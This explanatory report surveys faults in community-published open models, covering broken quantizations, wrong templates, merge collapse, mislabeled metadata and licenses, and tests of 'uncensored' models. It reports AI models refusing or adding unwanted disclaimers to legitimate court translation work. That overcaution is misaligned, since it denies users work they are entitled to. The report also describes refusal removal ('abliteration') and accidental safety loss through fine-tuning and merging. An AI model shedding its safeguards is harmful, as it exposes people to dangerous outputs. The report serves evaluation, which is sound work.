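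Reports about larger models are harder to interpret. In *Q2 and Q3 model returning gibberish*, atthoriqgf reports that two-bit and three-bit files of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model produced endless nonsense, while the four-bit and six-bit files worked. A model of that size should tolerate compression well, and the user ran it on an AMD graphics card, so the software for that card could equally be at fault. Nobody replied to confirm the problem.

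### Wrong chat templates

A model with good weights can also fail because the software formats its input incorrectly, as happened with the two DeepSeek coding files that TheBloke converted without a chat template.

Patodiya's explanation of those failures also changed. In the first version of the audit, the two files did badly on a server with an Nvidia graphics card and well on an Apple laptop, and Patodiya concluded that the fault depended on the hardware. The low scores were real, but the revised version attributes them to the template, so the two machines had presumably been formatting the conversation differently.

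The chat template that reaches the model may differ from the one in the model's file. Hugging Face can send GGUF files directly to Ollama, with a chat template supplied separately. In *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user reports that a repackager's copy of Google's Gemma 4 contained the correct template, but that Hugging Face supplied a different one alongside it. Inspecting the file alone would not have revealed the problem. The user saw the same problem with copies from several large repackagers, but not with Ollama's own version, and did not know whether the repackagers or Hugging Face had caused it.

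### The tokenizer fault of 2024

Many tokenizers first split text into rough chunks, such as words, numbers and punctuation, and then build tokens within each chunk. The rule for the first step, called pre-tokenization, varies between models. One rule may keep a long number whole, while another cuts it into groups of three digits. If the software uses the wrong rule, the tokens still spell out the user's text correctly, but in combinations that were rare or absent in the model's training data.

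Until April 2024, llama.cpp did not record in its files which BPE pre-processing rule a model needed. In *llama : improve BPE pre-processing + LLaMA 3 and Deepseek support*, the maintainer ggerganov (2024) added a field for the rule to the GGUF format and a more prominent warning for files that lack it.

Twelve of the 26 official files that still lack the field scored badly, but they may have had other problems. Files without the field tend to be old, and older models are often weaker at programming. TheBloke's DeepSeek files presumably lack the field too, since Patodiya notes that they appeared months before the fix, yet with the right template they solved about 60 percent of the benchmark. For that model, at least, the tokenizer fault did much less harm, if any, than the missing template. To find out whether the missing field lowered the 12 files' scores, someone would have to add the correct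 field to each and test it again.

The same fault also appeared in community derivatives, including uncensored ones. In *Missing pre-tokenizer type*, a user reports the warning from a version of Llama 3 70B described as "abliterated", a common name for one method of removing refusals. The publisher was puzzled because they had converted the model with a copy of llama.cpp downloaded the day before. The likely explanation was that llama.cpp then came with two conversion scripts, and the publisher had used the one that did not support Llama 3. The publisher later released corrected files in a separate repository.

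In *GGUF files have tokenizer issues*, JohannesGaessler reported that files from the repackager QuantFactory triggered the warning. QuantFactory replied that it had made them after the fix, so a recent conversion date doesn't guarantee that a file is free of the problem. Nobody in either discussion measured how much worse the models had become.

Corrections also depend on a volunteer remembering to make them. In *It seems the quants were created before the BPE pre-tokenizer fix?*, skruse asked a repackager to redo some affected files. The repackager agreed to do it that day but forgot, and replaced the files only after a reminder. Anyone who had already downloaded a faulty copy would have kept it unless they happened to check the page again.

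## Faults introduced by fine-tuning and merging

A compressed model should behave like the original, so any loss of ability is a fault. Damage is harder to recognize after fine-tuning or merging, because people do these to change the model. The new ability depends on the same weights as the old ones, so a publisher who tests only the new task will miss any damage to the model's other abilities.

Fine-tuning a model for one subject can make it worse at others, even when professional developers do it. Researchers call this loss forgetting. The Qwen team trained its general 7-billion-parameter model further to make one specialist in mathematics and another in coding. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for all three on six benchmarks, one of which consists of math problems. The general model averaged 68.0 percent, the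 coding specialist 64.8 and the math specialist 61.5. Both specialists still work, but someone who used the math model for general questions would do worse than with the general model.

### Fine-tunes that score below their base model

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested 48 published fine-tunes, 12 for each of four Llama and Qwen models. Only 12 of the 48 beat their base model on the average of 16 general benchmarks, and the average fine-tune lost 1.1 percentage points. The number that beat their base may be only five, because elsewhere in the paper the best fine-tune of each Qwen model scores below its base. Most of the losses were probably small, though, and many of the models were specialists in subjects such as finance, where a slightly lower general score may be acceptable.

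Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) ran a larger test in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*. For each of four model families, they took the 300 most popular full fine-tunes and 100 random ones, and did the same for adapters where enough existed. About a quarter of the 1,600 full fine-tunes dropped out, apparently because they would not download or run. They tested the remaining models, about 2,000 including adapters, on questions about science, common sense, general knowledge, math and programming.

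| Family | Models tested | Average score of a random pick | Best official version | Approximate share ranked below the official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 479 | 58.8% | 71.6% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 650 | 59.9% | 78.3% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B | 280 | 43.1% | 55.6% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 617 | 60.1% | 71.3% | 93% |

Kahana and colleagues write that the vast majority of uploads are "low-quality or broken", but they neither define "broken" nor count the broken models. They report that most models scored more than 10 percent below the best one in their family, but a model can score that much lower and still be useful. Fine-tunes also do not always start from the best official version, so a lower score does not prove that fine-tuning did damage. Some rarely downloaded models were much better than the official ones. One of these, a Llama fine-tune, scored 96.0 percent on math,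 compared with 83.2 percent for the official model.

Low scores can also reflect a change in the form of a model's answers. A model learns the form of its training examples as well as their content, and may overfit to that form, matching it so closely that it handles other inputs badly. A model trained only on questions with one-word answers may start answering everything in one word. Kahana and colleagues allowed 50 tokens for a multiple-choice answer, so a model that had learned to reason at length first could run out of tokens before answering.

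*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that only 2 of 7 medical language models were significantly better than their general-purpose base models at medical questions when each model was given its own best prompt. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that when medical models and their base models both received further training on the test tasks, the medical models kept an advantage on questions of medical knowledge. On questions about clinical notes, however, the medical models won only 6.7 percent of comparisons and tied in 90.7 percent. These models work, but many of them give users little reason to choose them over the base models.

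### Unintended loss of safety behavior

Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on only 100 harmless examples severely reduced a model's safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attempts to get harmful answers from Llama 2 and Mistral models succeeded more often after the models were trained on math, sentiment or code. The publisher of a math model has little reason to test for this, and filtering out toxic training data would not prevent it because the data is harmless.

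The cause of this loss is not settled. *Unforgotten Safety* treats it as another case of forgetting. *DataShield* (2026) reports instead that the model still recognizes harmful requests but has become more willing to answer requests in general. The second explanation fits a finding, summarized in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to do the most damage. These examples contain nothing dangerous, but they may teach a model to begin an orderly answer immediately.

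These experiments don't establish how often published fine-tunes lose safety by accident. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) covers published fine-tunes of two small models, but the researchers deliberately included some whose publishers had removed refusals or trained on harmful data. An average over that sample would combine accidental losses of safety with intentional ones.

### Variation between training runs

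Two people can train the same model on the same data with the same settings and get different results. Training uses random numbers to order the examples and set the starting values of any new weights. The seed, a number the user can choose, determines these numbers. Many publishers leave it at 42, the default in a common training program, but *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds and found none, including 42, that was consistently better.

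A model card usually describes only one run. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, examined the cards of the 100 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face in October 2026 and of 200 drawn at random from the next 4,900. Of the 198 cards in the random group, 73 percent gave test scores, three (1.5 percent) gave results from more than one run, and none gave a failure rate for runs. Of the 98 cards in the top group, 49 percent gave test scores, and none gave results from more than one run or a failure rate. Two cards in the whole sample reported that the published model was the best of three seeds.

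The researchers then measured how much results vary between runs. They trained nine models to detect false answers to questions, using four amounts of training data for each, and repeated each of the 36 combinations 59 times. They counted a run as failed if its balanced accuracy was below 0.70; guessing would score 0.50. With RoBERTa-large and 2,000 training examples, most runs scored about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 failed, several of them with scores close to chance. The average was 0.884, but almost no individual run scored close to that. Of the 27 combinations whose average reached 0.70, 15 failed in more than one run in ten.

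Someone who uses a failed detector may not notice the failure. The detector may flag no answers, which is also what a working detector does when there are no false answers to find.

A few successful runs are weak evidence that a training method is reliable. If a method fails one time in ten, five runs will all succeed 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), and it takes 22 runs to bring that probability below 10 percent. Success on one dataset also may not carry over to another. BERT-base never failed in 59 runs on the original task with 500 examples, but the same procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs on a related task about dialogue.

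These results measure how often repeated training runs fail, not how often published files are faulty. A publisher who checks the model will probably discard a collapsed run, but one who uploads the first result untested might publish it. Most of the experiments used classifiers, so the rates may not apply to chat models.

### How merging works

Programs such as MergeKit make merging easy. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of merged models. There are three main ways to combine models.

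Weight averaging sets each weight in the merged model to the mean of its values in the parent models. The parents normally need to share a base model. Two models trained separately from scratch may use the same position in the network for different purposes, so the average of their weights has no useful meaning.

Adding task differences starts from the base model. The software subtracts the base weights from each fine-tuned model to find what training changed, then adds the changes back together:

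merged weights = base weights + λ × (change 1 + change 2 + …)

The multiplier λ controls the strength of the merge. With two parents and λ = 0.5, the result is the same as a plain average.

Suppose a base model has only two weights, and that training on math changes them by (+1, 0) while training on French changes them by (−1, +1). The average change is (0, +0.5). Averaging erases the math change, because the French training moved the first weight equally far in the other direction, and it halves the French change to the second weight. Setting λ to 1 adds the two changes in full and gives (0, +1). This restores the second weight's change, but no value of λ can restore the math change, because the two changes to the first weight sum to zero.

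Some methods, such as TIES, try to reduce such conflicts. TIES discards small changes, finds the prevailing direction of change for each weight, and drops changes in the opposite direction. This can protect a change that most parents share, but it loses what the other parents learned at that weight.

A stacked merge copies whole layers from the parent models without averaging them. It might take its early layers from one parent and its later layers from another. The first layer after the join then receives input from a layer it never trained with, and it may not handle that input well.

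### When merges collapse

Lee and colleagues built 22 merges from four model families, with two to eight parents each. They called a merge destructive if it scored more than 10 points below the base model on average, or if its perplexity exceeded 100. Seven merges were destructive. The other 15 scored no more than a point below the base model.

Merging Qwen's math and coding specialist models caused a severe collapse. At half strength (half of the average change), the merged model scored 49.5 percent on the six benchmarks, far below either parent. At full strength, it scored 28.8 percent, roughly what guessing would achieve, and its perplexity rose from 8.6 to about 460,000. It also solved none of the problems in a standard programming test.

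The likely explanation is that a fine-tuned model's changes work together, so when averaging cancels some of them, the rest act like noise. Lee and colleagues measure the conflict by the variance of the changes to each weight, which in the example above is 1 for the first weight and 0.25 for the second. They combine this variance with the strength of the merge and the number of parents into a score that takes minutes to compute. The score exceeded their threshold for five of the seven destructive merges and none of the harmless ones.

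More training makes conflict between merged models worse. In one experiment, one small Qwen model was trained on Japanese text and another on medical abstracts. Merging them after a billion tokens of training each did no harm. After another billion at five times the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment), both models were better in their own subjects, but their merge scored 20.3 points below the base model. Someone who had tested only the two parent models would have expected the merge to be better.

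A merge may be harmless only because it changed the model very little. When Lee and colleagues reduced the change made by the failed math-and-code merge to 2.2 percent of its original size, the model scored 68.1 percent because it was nearly identical to the base model.

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, used a stricter test, comparing each merged model with its specialist parents on the tasks those parents had been trained for. They formed 25 random groups of eight adapters for Mistral-7B and merged each group. In two-thirds of the groups, performance on the worst-affected task fell by more than 30 percent, and only one group lost no more than 10 percent on every task. The choice of tasks mattered far more than the merging method. Replacing a single incompatible task in one group cut the worst loss from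 71 percent to between 18 and 19 percent.

The two studies define failure differently. In the two-weight example, a merged model that lost its math training but otherwise matched the base would be harmless by Lee and colleagues' definition and a failure by Cao and colleagues'. A user who downloads a merge for its combined skills would probably consider it a failure. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gains claimed for many merging methods shrink or disappear when a task requires several of the parent models' skills at once.

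Merges of ordinary community fine-tunes seem less likely to collapse. Hitit and colleagues merged random selections of their 48 models by adding the models' weight differences from the base model. With two parents, 49 percent of merges beat the base model on general benchmarks. With four, 88 percent did, and with six or more, all did, although the average gain was only about one point. More elaborate methods could do worse. Merges of all 12 parents using one such method, Iso-C, never beat the base model and scored 5.4 points below it on average.

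None of these results gives a collapse rate for published merges, because the researchers built all the merges themselves. Hobbyists may try many combinations and publish only the best, or publish the first without testing it. Their parent models may also differ from those in the studies. *MergeBench* (2025) reports training its own specialists partly because the quality of models on Hugging Face varies widely and is hard to verify at scale.

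### Mismatched parts and faulty parents

Parent models can be incompatible even if they share a base model. A language model stores a row of weights for each token in its tokenizer's vocabulary. If row 5,000 stands for "river" in one parent and "tax" in the other, averaging the rows produces weights that represent neither word. Merging may cause an error if the vocabularies differ in length, but if they differ only in order, it can finish without one. *MergeBench* cites CodeLlama and Llama-2-Chat as an example of parents with different tokenization or architecture. Both derive from Llama 2, but merging them seriously reduced performance.

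A merged model also needs one chat template and one set of end-of-reply tokens. If the publisher copies these from a parent that contributed little to the merged model's behavior, the model may receive conversations in an unfamiliar format or keep writing after it has answered. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) stacked layers from base models and their chat versions. MergeKit took the input layer, which reads tokens, from one parent and the output layer, which chooses the next token, from the other. The paper used the base model's tokenizer, which had the same vocabulary as the chat model's, but set the end-of-text tokens separately. A less careful publisher could easily miss that step. No one seems to have counted how many published merges have the wrong template.

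Faults in a parent can pass to its descendants. If one weight in a parent holds an invalid number, as in one of the spam classifiers that Salman and colleagues listed, any average that includes that weight is also invalid. Other faults may be diluted. A parent that has lost its programming ability may reduce the merged model's ability without destroying it. A user who sees only the final model can't easily tell which parent was responsible, especially if the model card names the parents wrongly.

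Weakened refusals can spread in the same way. For each of the four base models, the parent models in Hitit and colleagues' study included at least one whose refusals had been removed. Many of the merges scored slightly better than the base model on general benchmarks, but those benchmarks did not measure whether the merges had become more willing to answer harmful requests. Lee and colleagues did not measure safety either, and they advise testing a merged model's safety separately before deployment.

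## Models that are not what their labels say

A model's label is everything the publisher tells users about it, including the repository's name, the file names, the model card and the metadata. Mislabeling is a false or misleading statement in any of these about the model's test scores, parent models, contents, precision or license.

A model card is mislabeled if it makes a false statement, such as reporting a wrong test score, but not if it merely omits the scores. Mislabeling is deceit only if the publisher knew the statement was false. Publishers may instead have copied a number from the parent model's card, run faulty test code, or picked the closest option from a menu that lacks the right one. Researchers rarely have evidence of intent, and some of the most striking figures on bad labels mostly count missing information rather than false statements. The label "uncensored" is also a claim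 about a model's contents, but testing it requires separate methods.

### Test scores

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam et al., 2025) reports that about 88 percent of model authors overstate their models' performance. The study tested the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that classify text as positive, negative or neutral.

The 88 percent is a share of only some of the 500 models. About 60 percent of the cards gave no score, and the researchers also left out the 10 percent that used a different measure and the 4 percent that produced errors. That leaves between about 130 and 200 models, depending on how much these groups overlap. The models that fell short of a reported score therefore make up between about 23 and 35 percent of the 500.

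It is also doubtful that these publishers overstated anything. Almost no card identified the data behind its score, so Kadasi and colleagues could not repeat the publishers' tests. Instead, they used three public datasets of tweets, product reviews and financial news, and counted a score as overstated if the model did worse on them than its card reported. But a model can do worse on a second test even if its publisher reported the first score honestly. If the two tests were equally hard, about half of all models would do worse by chance. Publishers also tend to test on text that resembles the model's training data, which makes a drop more likely.

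Language may explain some of the gap. More than 20 of the 50 most downloaded models in the sample have names that refer to a language other than English, such as German, Arabic or Japanese, but the tweets and the financial news are in English. Kadasi and colleagues single out one German model as popular but poor because it ranked 266th on the easier tweets, but a poor result on English text is not evidence that a German model was falsely labelled.

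The researchers also collected 1,000 Reddit comments that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. On these comments, the models' average score was 0.41 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.74 on their model cards. The test was hard even for people, as the four human annotators had an agreement score of only 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The study is better evidence that a score on a model card does little to predict how the model will handle other text. It also found that about 23 percent of the models gave their answers as ambiguous labels, such as bare numbers, with no explanation of which one meant positive. A user who guesses wrong will get terrible results even if the model is good.

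To show that a score is false, someone has to repeat the same test under the same conditions, and some users try. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face and reports complaints that published benchmark results were hard to reproduce. However, benchmarks came up only 12 times, and the models were mostly from large developers.

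### Reflection 70B

The best-known dispute over a community model's scores began in September 2024, when Matt Shumer, the head of the AI writing company HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B and called it the world's top open-source model. He described it as a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, trained to detect and correct its own mistakes before answering. Its published scores rivaled those of the leading commercial models of the time. They included 89.9 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 99.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

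People who ran the uploaded weights could not reproduce these results. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that the model did no better on MMLU than the older Llama 3 70B, and worse than Llama 3.1 70B. Users who compared the weights concluded that the model was based on Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. Shumer blamed a faulty upload, posted new files and gave some testers access to a privately hosted version. That version did better, but not as well as the announcement had claimed. Some users suspected that it was passing their questions to another company's model.

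In October, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data, published a review of what had gone wrong. He reported that a bug in his test code had inflated the two math scores. After he fixed it, the GSM8K score fell to about 95 percent, and the score on MATH, a harder test, fell from about 80 percent to about 71. He denied that the hosted version had used another company's model.

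Shumer said the first upload was not the model he had tested, and Chaudhary said some of the scores were also wrong. Both errors could have come from carelessness. Testers found the problem within days because the claim was so large that many of them tried the model. A modest exaggeration on an obscure model's card would not attract that much attention, so this case doesn't show how common false scores are.

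### Missing and incorrect metadata

Liu and colleagues also cite a study covering 1.82 million models and write that 96 percent of models have at least one critical metadata field that is missing or incorrect, but that figure comes from a sample of 378. *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected metadata on all 1.82 million models and checked its quality only for the sample, which was drawn at random from the 24,686 text-generation models in the top 10 percent by downloads. Chen and colleagues found a fault in 363 of the 378.

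| Field | Fault | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | missing | 82.8% of 378 |
| Training data | missing | 285 of the 371 that should name it (76.8%) |
| Chat template | missing | 105 of the 311 that use one (33.8%) |
| License | missing | 28.3% of 378 |
| Parent | missing | 79 of 251 derivatives (31.5%) |
| Parent | wrong | 5 of the 177 that name one (2.8%) |

The researchers checked whether the stated parent was correct, but they checked the other four fields only for whether they were filled in. So at most five of the 378 models, or 1.3 percent, could have been counted for incorrect information. The rest of the 96 percent were counted because information was missing, mostly test scores. A card with an invented score or the wrong license would have passed. Some of the gaps may also be harmless. Chen and colleagues looked for the template on the model card, but a model can work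 properly if its template is only in the tokenizer settings.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components and where they came from. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an open-source program to generate one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The program scored each list for completeness out of 100, and the average was 54.31.

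That average makes the documentation look better than it is, because 20 of the 100 points are for required fields such as a format version and a serial number, and every model got all 20. Scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7. In the model-card category, worth 30 points, the average model had only 19.5 percent of the information the program looked for. About 39 percent of models named a dataset, 17 percent described technical limitations and 10 percent had a safety assessment.

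Some of these figures probably reflect the program's limitations as much as the models themselves. The program found no test results for any of the 97,940 models, although Chen and colleagues found scores for about 17 percent of their sample. Most models in both studies generate text, so the program almost certainly missed some scores.

It also found that nearly every list had a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions (0.22 percent) were more than placeholder text. The 269 models with the highest score included many GGUF copies of well-known models. A repackager can get a good score by copying the original developer's documentation, even if the conversion has made some of it untrue.

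*Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) reports that over 31 percent of models had no card at all in March 2025. This is close to Laufer and colleagues' figure and well below Horwitz and colleagues'.

### Parents and versions

Publishers who name a parent model usually name it correctly. Five of 177 models named the wrong parent, so the true error rate among popular text-generation models is probably between 1 and 6 percent. Derivatives that name no parent are a bigger concern for users. Even large developers leave the parent field blank, as Google did for the chat version of its Gemma 2B model.

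Some of the errors occur because Hugging Face's short list of relations between a model and its parent has no option for a model that someone has only converted to another file format. The mlx-community account converted Qwen's Qwen3-0.6B in this way, and the entry describes the result as a fine-tune. The entry names the right parent, but a user would wrongly conclude that someone had trained the model further.

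A list of parents can also be too long to be informative. The entry for one merged model, BAHAMUTH-PURGED-3.2-1B, lists 65 parents. The entry for a compressed copy of it also lists 65, although the copy was presumably made directly from the merged model. Anyone tracing the copy's origins from its metadata would miss that step, which is the most important one.

Accurate labels can go out of date. Chen and colleagues tracked Hugging Face for 17 weeks in 2025 and found that publishers deleted an average of 127 parent models a week, which left 528 descendants untraceable. About 8 percent of all models had at least one substantive update after release, judging by the titles publishers gave their changes. Only 0.1 percent used the metadata field that points to a newer version. If a publisher replaces a model's weights without updating its card, the test scores on the card still refer to the old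 weights.

A model's version number is a poor guide to how much the model has changed. Ajibode (2024) studied language model releases on Hugging Face and found no significant difference between the changes in major releases and those in minor ones. In ordinary software, a jump from version 1 to version 2 often means that something important has changed, but model publishers often seem to choose the number arbitrarily.

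### Licenses

A license label is usually a single word or abbreviation in the metadata, such as "MIT" or "Apache-2.0". These two licenses are permissive, which means they allow almost any use as long as anyone who redistributes the work includes the license text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) looked for both in 4,077 models with permissive labels, each part of a chain from a known dataset to a working application.

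The study found the full license text in only 4.2 percent of the models, and both the text and a copyright notice in 3.2 percent. Among applications on GitHub, 74.2 percent had both the text and the notice. Publishers on Hugging Face seem to treat the label as enough, perhaps because the site displays it prominently. A missing license text doesn't make the label false, since a publisher who selects "MIT" presumably means it. But the permission and its conditions are in the text, so a company that relies on the label alone takes a legal risk.

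A more serious error is to give a derivative a license that its parent does not allow. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) reports "license drift" in 8.05 percent of the links between fine-tunes and their parents. The rate of violations may be lower, because some licenses let people publish derivatives under different terms. The same study found that 56.67 percent of adapters had no license label. Anyone who uses an adapter needs to check the base model's license, whether or not the adapter has a label.

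Vague license labels complicate these counts. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) treats the label "other" as unknown, but acknowledges that some publishers who use it may have deliberately chosen a specific license. According to *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities*, publishers often select "other" because Hugging Face had not yet added the right license to its menu, or because they don't know the options.

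Estimates of how many models have a license label depend heavily on which models researchers count. Erfan and colleagues found a label for 73 percent of models with more than 100 downloads, which fits Chen and colleagues' result for popular text-generation models. Horwitz and colleagues found license details for only 8 percent, but they counted models across the hub, most of which have few users. None of these studies measures how many of the stated licenses are wrong, which would require reading the terms of every ancestor model and dataset.

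### Precision

A file's name can also be misleading about how much the model is compressed. Patodiya found that the Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B files labeled two-bit and three-bit in the Ollama library use 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight.

This happens because the Q2_K and Q3_K formats store weights in groups of 256, and every row of a weight matrix has to divide evenly into these groups. Rows in this small model are 896 weights long, which makes three and a half groups, so the conversion software switches to a four-bit format with smaller groups. It did this for 96 to 144 of the model's 169 weight matrices, depending on the file.

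The four-bit formats take about 4.5 bits per weight, including the shared scales, and the software probably kept some of the other matrices at higher precision. For example, if a quarter of the weights took 8.5 bits and the rest took 4.5, the average would be 5.5.

The name records the setting that the converter chose, but it is misleading as a description of the file. At 5.4 bits per weight, a model with half a billion parameters is about 340 megabytes, compared with about 160 at the usual 2.6 bits for Q2_K. The user gets a larger file than expected and probably a better model. But a researcher who compared the Qwen coding models by file name might conclude that the smallest one tolerates two-bit compression remarkably well, when nobody had compressed it that far.

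The meaning of a precision label can also change over time. Ollama's Q2_K file of Phi-3.5-mini uses 2.96 bits per weight. The current version of llama.cpp stores 32 of the model's matrices more precisely under the same label, which brings the average to 3.16 bits. This small difference raised the uncalibrated model's score from 0 to 21 of the 164 benchmark tasks, even though both files are correctly labeled Q2_K.

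The bit count in a file's name is not a reliable guide to its size. Ollama's largest three-bit file of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B is 1.7 gigabytes and one of its four-bit files is 1.8 gigabytes, but only the four-bit file works.

### One file under several names

Files from different publishers can be the same conversion, though users may assume otherwise. Patodiya found Ollama's failing two-bit Phi-3.5-mini in three Hugging Face uploads as well. Two of the uploads, under unrelated names, were byte-for-byte identical to Ollama's file. The third had the same weights but was not an identical file. All four copies fail because of the conversion recipe.

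The reposted copies are misleading because they appear to be independent, though reposting a file is not mislabeling in itself and the uploaders may not have known that it didn't work. A user who gets nonsense from one copy might sensibly try another publisher's. If that fails too, the user may conclude that Phi-3.5-mini cannot work at two bits, when both attempts used the same weights.

Researchers can make this mistake too, because they often investigate a bad file by comparing it with someone else's conversion. Comparing checksums would have exposed the two identical copies but not the third, because any difference in metadata changes the whole file's checksum. Patodiya found the third by comparing the weights.

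No one appears to have counted how many files on the hubs are copies of one another. Until someone does, several uploads of a model that all work, or all fail, may be only one piece of evidence.

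## Whether uncensored models do what they claim

Users may take "uncensored" in a model's name to mean that the model refuses less often than its parent, that its answers meet the request, and that it can still do what its parent could. A publisher may intend only the first of these.

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the request contains the word "kill", and someone publishes an uncensored version. If the new version explains how to switch off the monitor, it refuses less but does not meet the request. If it gives the right command but gets sums wrong that the original model got right, it meets the request but has lost ability. If it replies with a string of random digits, whether it has complied depends on how the evaluator defines compliance.

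A researcher needs the parent model for comparison to test the first and third claims, and needs to know what a good answer looks like to test the second. The broadest available test of published uncensored models covered only the first claim.

### Compliance in 20 published models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) compared 20 uncensored models with five original ones. Each model received 50 requests that a safety-trained model should decline, on subjects such as fraud, discrimination and misinformation. On average, the uncensored models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests and the originals with 19.2 percent.

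He chose the 20 from several thousand repositories he found by searching for words such as "uncensored". A script kept the models that could run locally, grouped them by family, and ranked each group by size, with extra weight for releases from the previous six months. The resulting sample covers a range of families but is not random. Ten of the 20 have Qwen in their names. None appears to have fewer than 14 billion parameters, although the most common size in his collection was about 8 billion. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the models people most often uncensor.

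Compliance rates varied widely within both groups, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points among the uncensored models and 12.0 among the originals. The most compliant uncensored model answered nearly every request. One of the originals, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its own larger model, complied with 39 percent of the requests, while the other four originals averaged about 14 percent. With only 50 requests, a single model's rate could easily be off by ten points in either direction, so small differences in rank mean little.

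The increase also depended on the subject. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions rose from almost zero to more than 75 percent, while compliance with requests for biased content rose the least. Some of the requests are unsafe only under particular laws. One asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which Chinese rules forbid but most users elsewhere would consider harmless.

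None of these details could explain a gap of 61 points, so the first claim holds for the group as a whole. But uncensored models still refuse some requests. About one request in five did not get a compliant answer, and only a small part of these failures were errors (0.6 percent of answers) or nonsense (2.6 percent).

### How researchers count refusals

Sokhansanj used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the answers into six categories, and counted both partial and full compliance as compliance. To check GPT-5's sorting, he labeled 300 answers himself and compared five candidate models' labels with his own. GPT-5's labels matched his on whether an answer complied 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 68.3 percent for the worst candidate, Llama 3.3 70B. But all the human labels came from Sokhansanj, who had also designed the test. Someone with a stricter idea of partial compliance might get a lower compliance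 rate from the same answers.

Searching the answers for stock refusal phrases takes much less work. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as compliant if it has at least ten characters, does not begin with an error message or a provider's block notice, and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. The paper acknowledges that this rule can wrongly flag a compliant reply that includes one of the phrases, and can miss an unusual refusal. For example, if the list included "I cannot", the rule would flag a reply beginning "I cannot recommend this soup enough". It could also miss a refusal that politely changed the subject.

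These two methods score broken models in opposite ways. Under the keyword rule, nearly all the gibberish from the two-bit Qwen file that Singh and colleagues tested would count as compliance. Sokhansanj counted nonsense and errors as non-compliance, so by his measure the same file would look as cautious as a model with excellent safety training, but neither result would measure its refusals.

The measured refusal rate can depend heavily on the method used. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports a refusal rate for eight community releases of 22.9 percent by counting keywords and 6.4 percent using an automated judge. There was no human check to show which figure was more accurate.

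Claims that a model is uncensored are hard to check partly because "I can't" has more than one meaning. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies refusals by the reason given and separates claims of inability from other grounds for declining. Under its guidelines, annotators ignore stock openings such as "As an AI language model", which give no reason by themselves. A model may lack a tool, access to a file or the necessary knowledge. If it has no way to open a web page, that is not censorship, and an uncensored version will not be able to open the page either.

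A count of refusals also misses answers that comply but add an unwanted warning. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use locally run models to translate and summarize rulings, some of which describe violent and sexual crimes in detail. The models sometimes refuse, or do the work but add a comment about how disturbing the material is. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in five original models in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*. They wrote 5,200 requests based on 100 passages from public rulings and ran each request three times.

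| Model | Refusals | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Gemma rarely refused to translate for the court, but it added a disclaimer to a quarter of its translations. Qwen3 neither refused nor added disclaimers, so an uncensored version would have nothing to fix in this job.

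Refusal rates also varied by language. Llama refused 13.6 percent of translations into French and 1.9 percent of those into German, so a test in one language can be a poor guide to another. The same request could also produce a refusal on one attempt and a translation on the next, so a user who tries one question once learns very little about how often a model refuses. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute 27 percent of the variation in outcomes to this randomness.

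The researchers then modified the Llama model. Across both tasks, its refusals fell from 6.8 percent to zero, but its disclaimers fell only from 7.9 to 5.1 percent. A test that counts only refusals would not detect the remaining disclaimers.

### Answers that do not meet the request

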